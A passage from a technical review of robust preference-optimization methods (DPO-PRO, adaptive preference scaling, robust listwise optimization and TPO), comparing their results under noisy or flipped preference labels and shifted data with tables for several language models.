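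They trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback, using soft labels from a reward model mixed with a share of reversed preferences. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the trained model's answer beat the dataset's chosen response, according to the reward model and to GPT-4o-mini.

| Training | Reward model, 0% reversed | 30% | 60% | GPT-4o-mini, 0% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
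| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level on the reward-model metrics, but at 30% noise both baselines beat all three versions. The formula suggests that this happens because DPO-PRO discards most of a signal that is still correct. At 30% noise a 90/10 comparison becomes 66/34, and with ρ = 0.1 the best margin drops from 0.66 to 0.04. At 60% the same comparison becomes 42/58, which favors the wrong response, and DPO-PRO does better because it learns almost nothing from it.

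In a second experiment, Llama-3-8B wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' calls to mothers. Without noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of preferences reversed, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%. Resistance to noise can't explain why DPO-PRO's win rate nearly doubled when noise was added.

### A separate scale for each pair

The Bradley-Terry loss is itself a worst case over a single label. Up to the constant log 2, it is the largest value of -pm minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from 1/2, where the adversary chooses a probability p. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, add a limit ρ₀ on that divergence. The dual gives each pair its own scale τ:

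minimum over τ between τ₀ and τ_max of [ τ log(1 + exp(-m/τ)) + (ρ₀ - log 2) τ ].

The best scale is the lower limit when annotators disagree enough that the entropy H(p) is above log 2 - ρ₀, and the upper limit otherwise. The best margin is this scale times the ordinary log-odds. With limits of 0.1 and 5 and ρ₀ = 0.2, the margin for a 60/40 comparison shrinks from 0.41 to 0.04, while the margin for a 90/10 comparison grows from 2.20 to 11.0.

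Although the loss is derived from a worst case, it shifts gradient toward the easy pairs. At these settings, every correctly ranked pair in the running batch has a gradient factor of about 0.195, and every misranked pair has about 0.805. The hardest pair's share of the total falls from 42% to 37%, and the easiest pair's rises from 2% to 9%. Hong and colleagues wanted rewards that distinguish clear preferences more sharply, a purpose they describe as separate from distributional robustness.

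On three simulated robot tasks, with preferences computed from the true reward, policies trained on the resulting reward models earned 6%, 9% and 28% more reward than those trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, while preference accuracy barely changed. In a dialogue task with Llama-2-7B, a variant with a quadratic penalty on τ raised the win rate over the starting model from 53.4% to 56.0%. Hong and colleagues did not test these models with added label noise or shifted data. A scale that widens the margins of 90/10 comparisons would also increase the loss on a 10% minority.

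### Rankings of several responses

For ranked lists, *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* lets the adversary move a probability of at most ρ from the recorded ranking to any other ranking of the same responses. This is a total variation ball around the label, and the loss becomes

(1 - ρ) × loss on the recorded ranking + ρ × loss on the worst ranking.

The ranking loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which picks the top response with probability proportional to exp(score), then picks each next response the same way from those that remain. The worst ranking lists the responses from lowest score to highest, so sorting finds it without searching every order. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss plus ρ(m)+.

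In the earlier comparison on UltraFeedback, worst-case weights on whole pairs did badly when a clearly inferior response was ranked first. The table gives the corresponding rank correlations for the listwise losses with Qwen3-8B.

| Training rankings | Ranking loss | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie errors in 40% | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
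| Near-tie errors in 100% | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank errors in 40% | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank errors in 100% | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

At ρ = 0.05 the robust loss does slightly better on every corrupted dataset and slightly worse on the clean one. At ρ = 0.10 it is worse in every row. So only a narrow range of radii is useful, and most of the advantage over the pairwise methods comes from using full rankings.

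When the model generated its own lists of four responses and a reward model ranked them, a radius of 0.05 raised the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen response from 23.8% to 28.9%, while a radius of 0.02 raised it to 24.2%.

### TPO: labels, prompts and groups together

*TPO* combines three adversaries. The first flips labels within each group, as derived above, and adds ρ(m)+ to the loss. The second shifts the prompt's embedding (the vectors that represent its tokens) by a small amount δ, with a penalty of γ‖δ‖²/2. The training code approximates the worst shift with a step of gradient ascent. The third changes the groups' shares within a total variation ball. The groups can be formed without annotators, and in the main experiment a clustering algorithm sorted the pairs into six groups by content.

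The training preferences mostly rewarded text expressing fear. The tests changed the reward to favor anger, made the groups equal in size, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, or did all of these at once. The table gives percent accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Changed reward, average | Changed reward, worst group | All shifts, average | All shifts, worst group |
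|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.9 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| Label set only | 83.3 | 80.0 | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| Group set only | 82.3 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| Prompt set only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| All three | 85.4 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 79.9 |

Most of the gain comes from the prompt set. The label set alone did not improve the worst group's accuracy when all the shifts occurred together, as expected of a loss that does not reweight comparisons. Averaged over the four shifts, the full method beat DPO on the worst group by 3.3 to 4.7 points for three models but by only 0.45 points for Llama-3.2-1B.

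With randomly flipped training labels, the label set generally beat DPO and stayed close to Dr. DPO, but rDPO did best. When an attacker instead flipped the pairs with the largest margins, the label set beat all the others at high flip rates.

Another test used label radii of 0.005 and 0.01 with Llama-3.1-8B on general benchmarks. On instruction following, DPO scored 75.4. TPO scored 77.6 with no label set, 79.6 at a radius of 0.005 and 77.5 at 0.01. At 0.005 the label set changes the gradient factor of any pair by at most 0.005, so the two-point gain is more likely noise than an effect of the label set.
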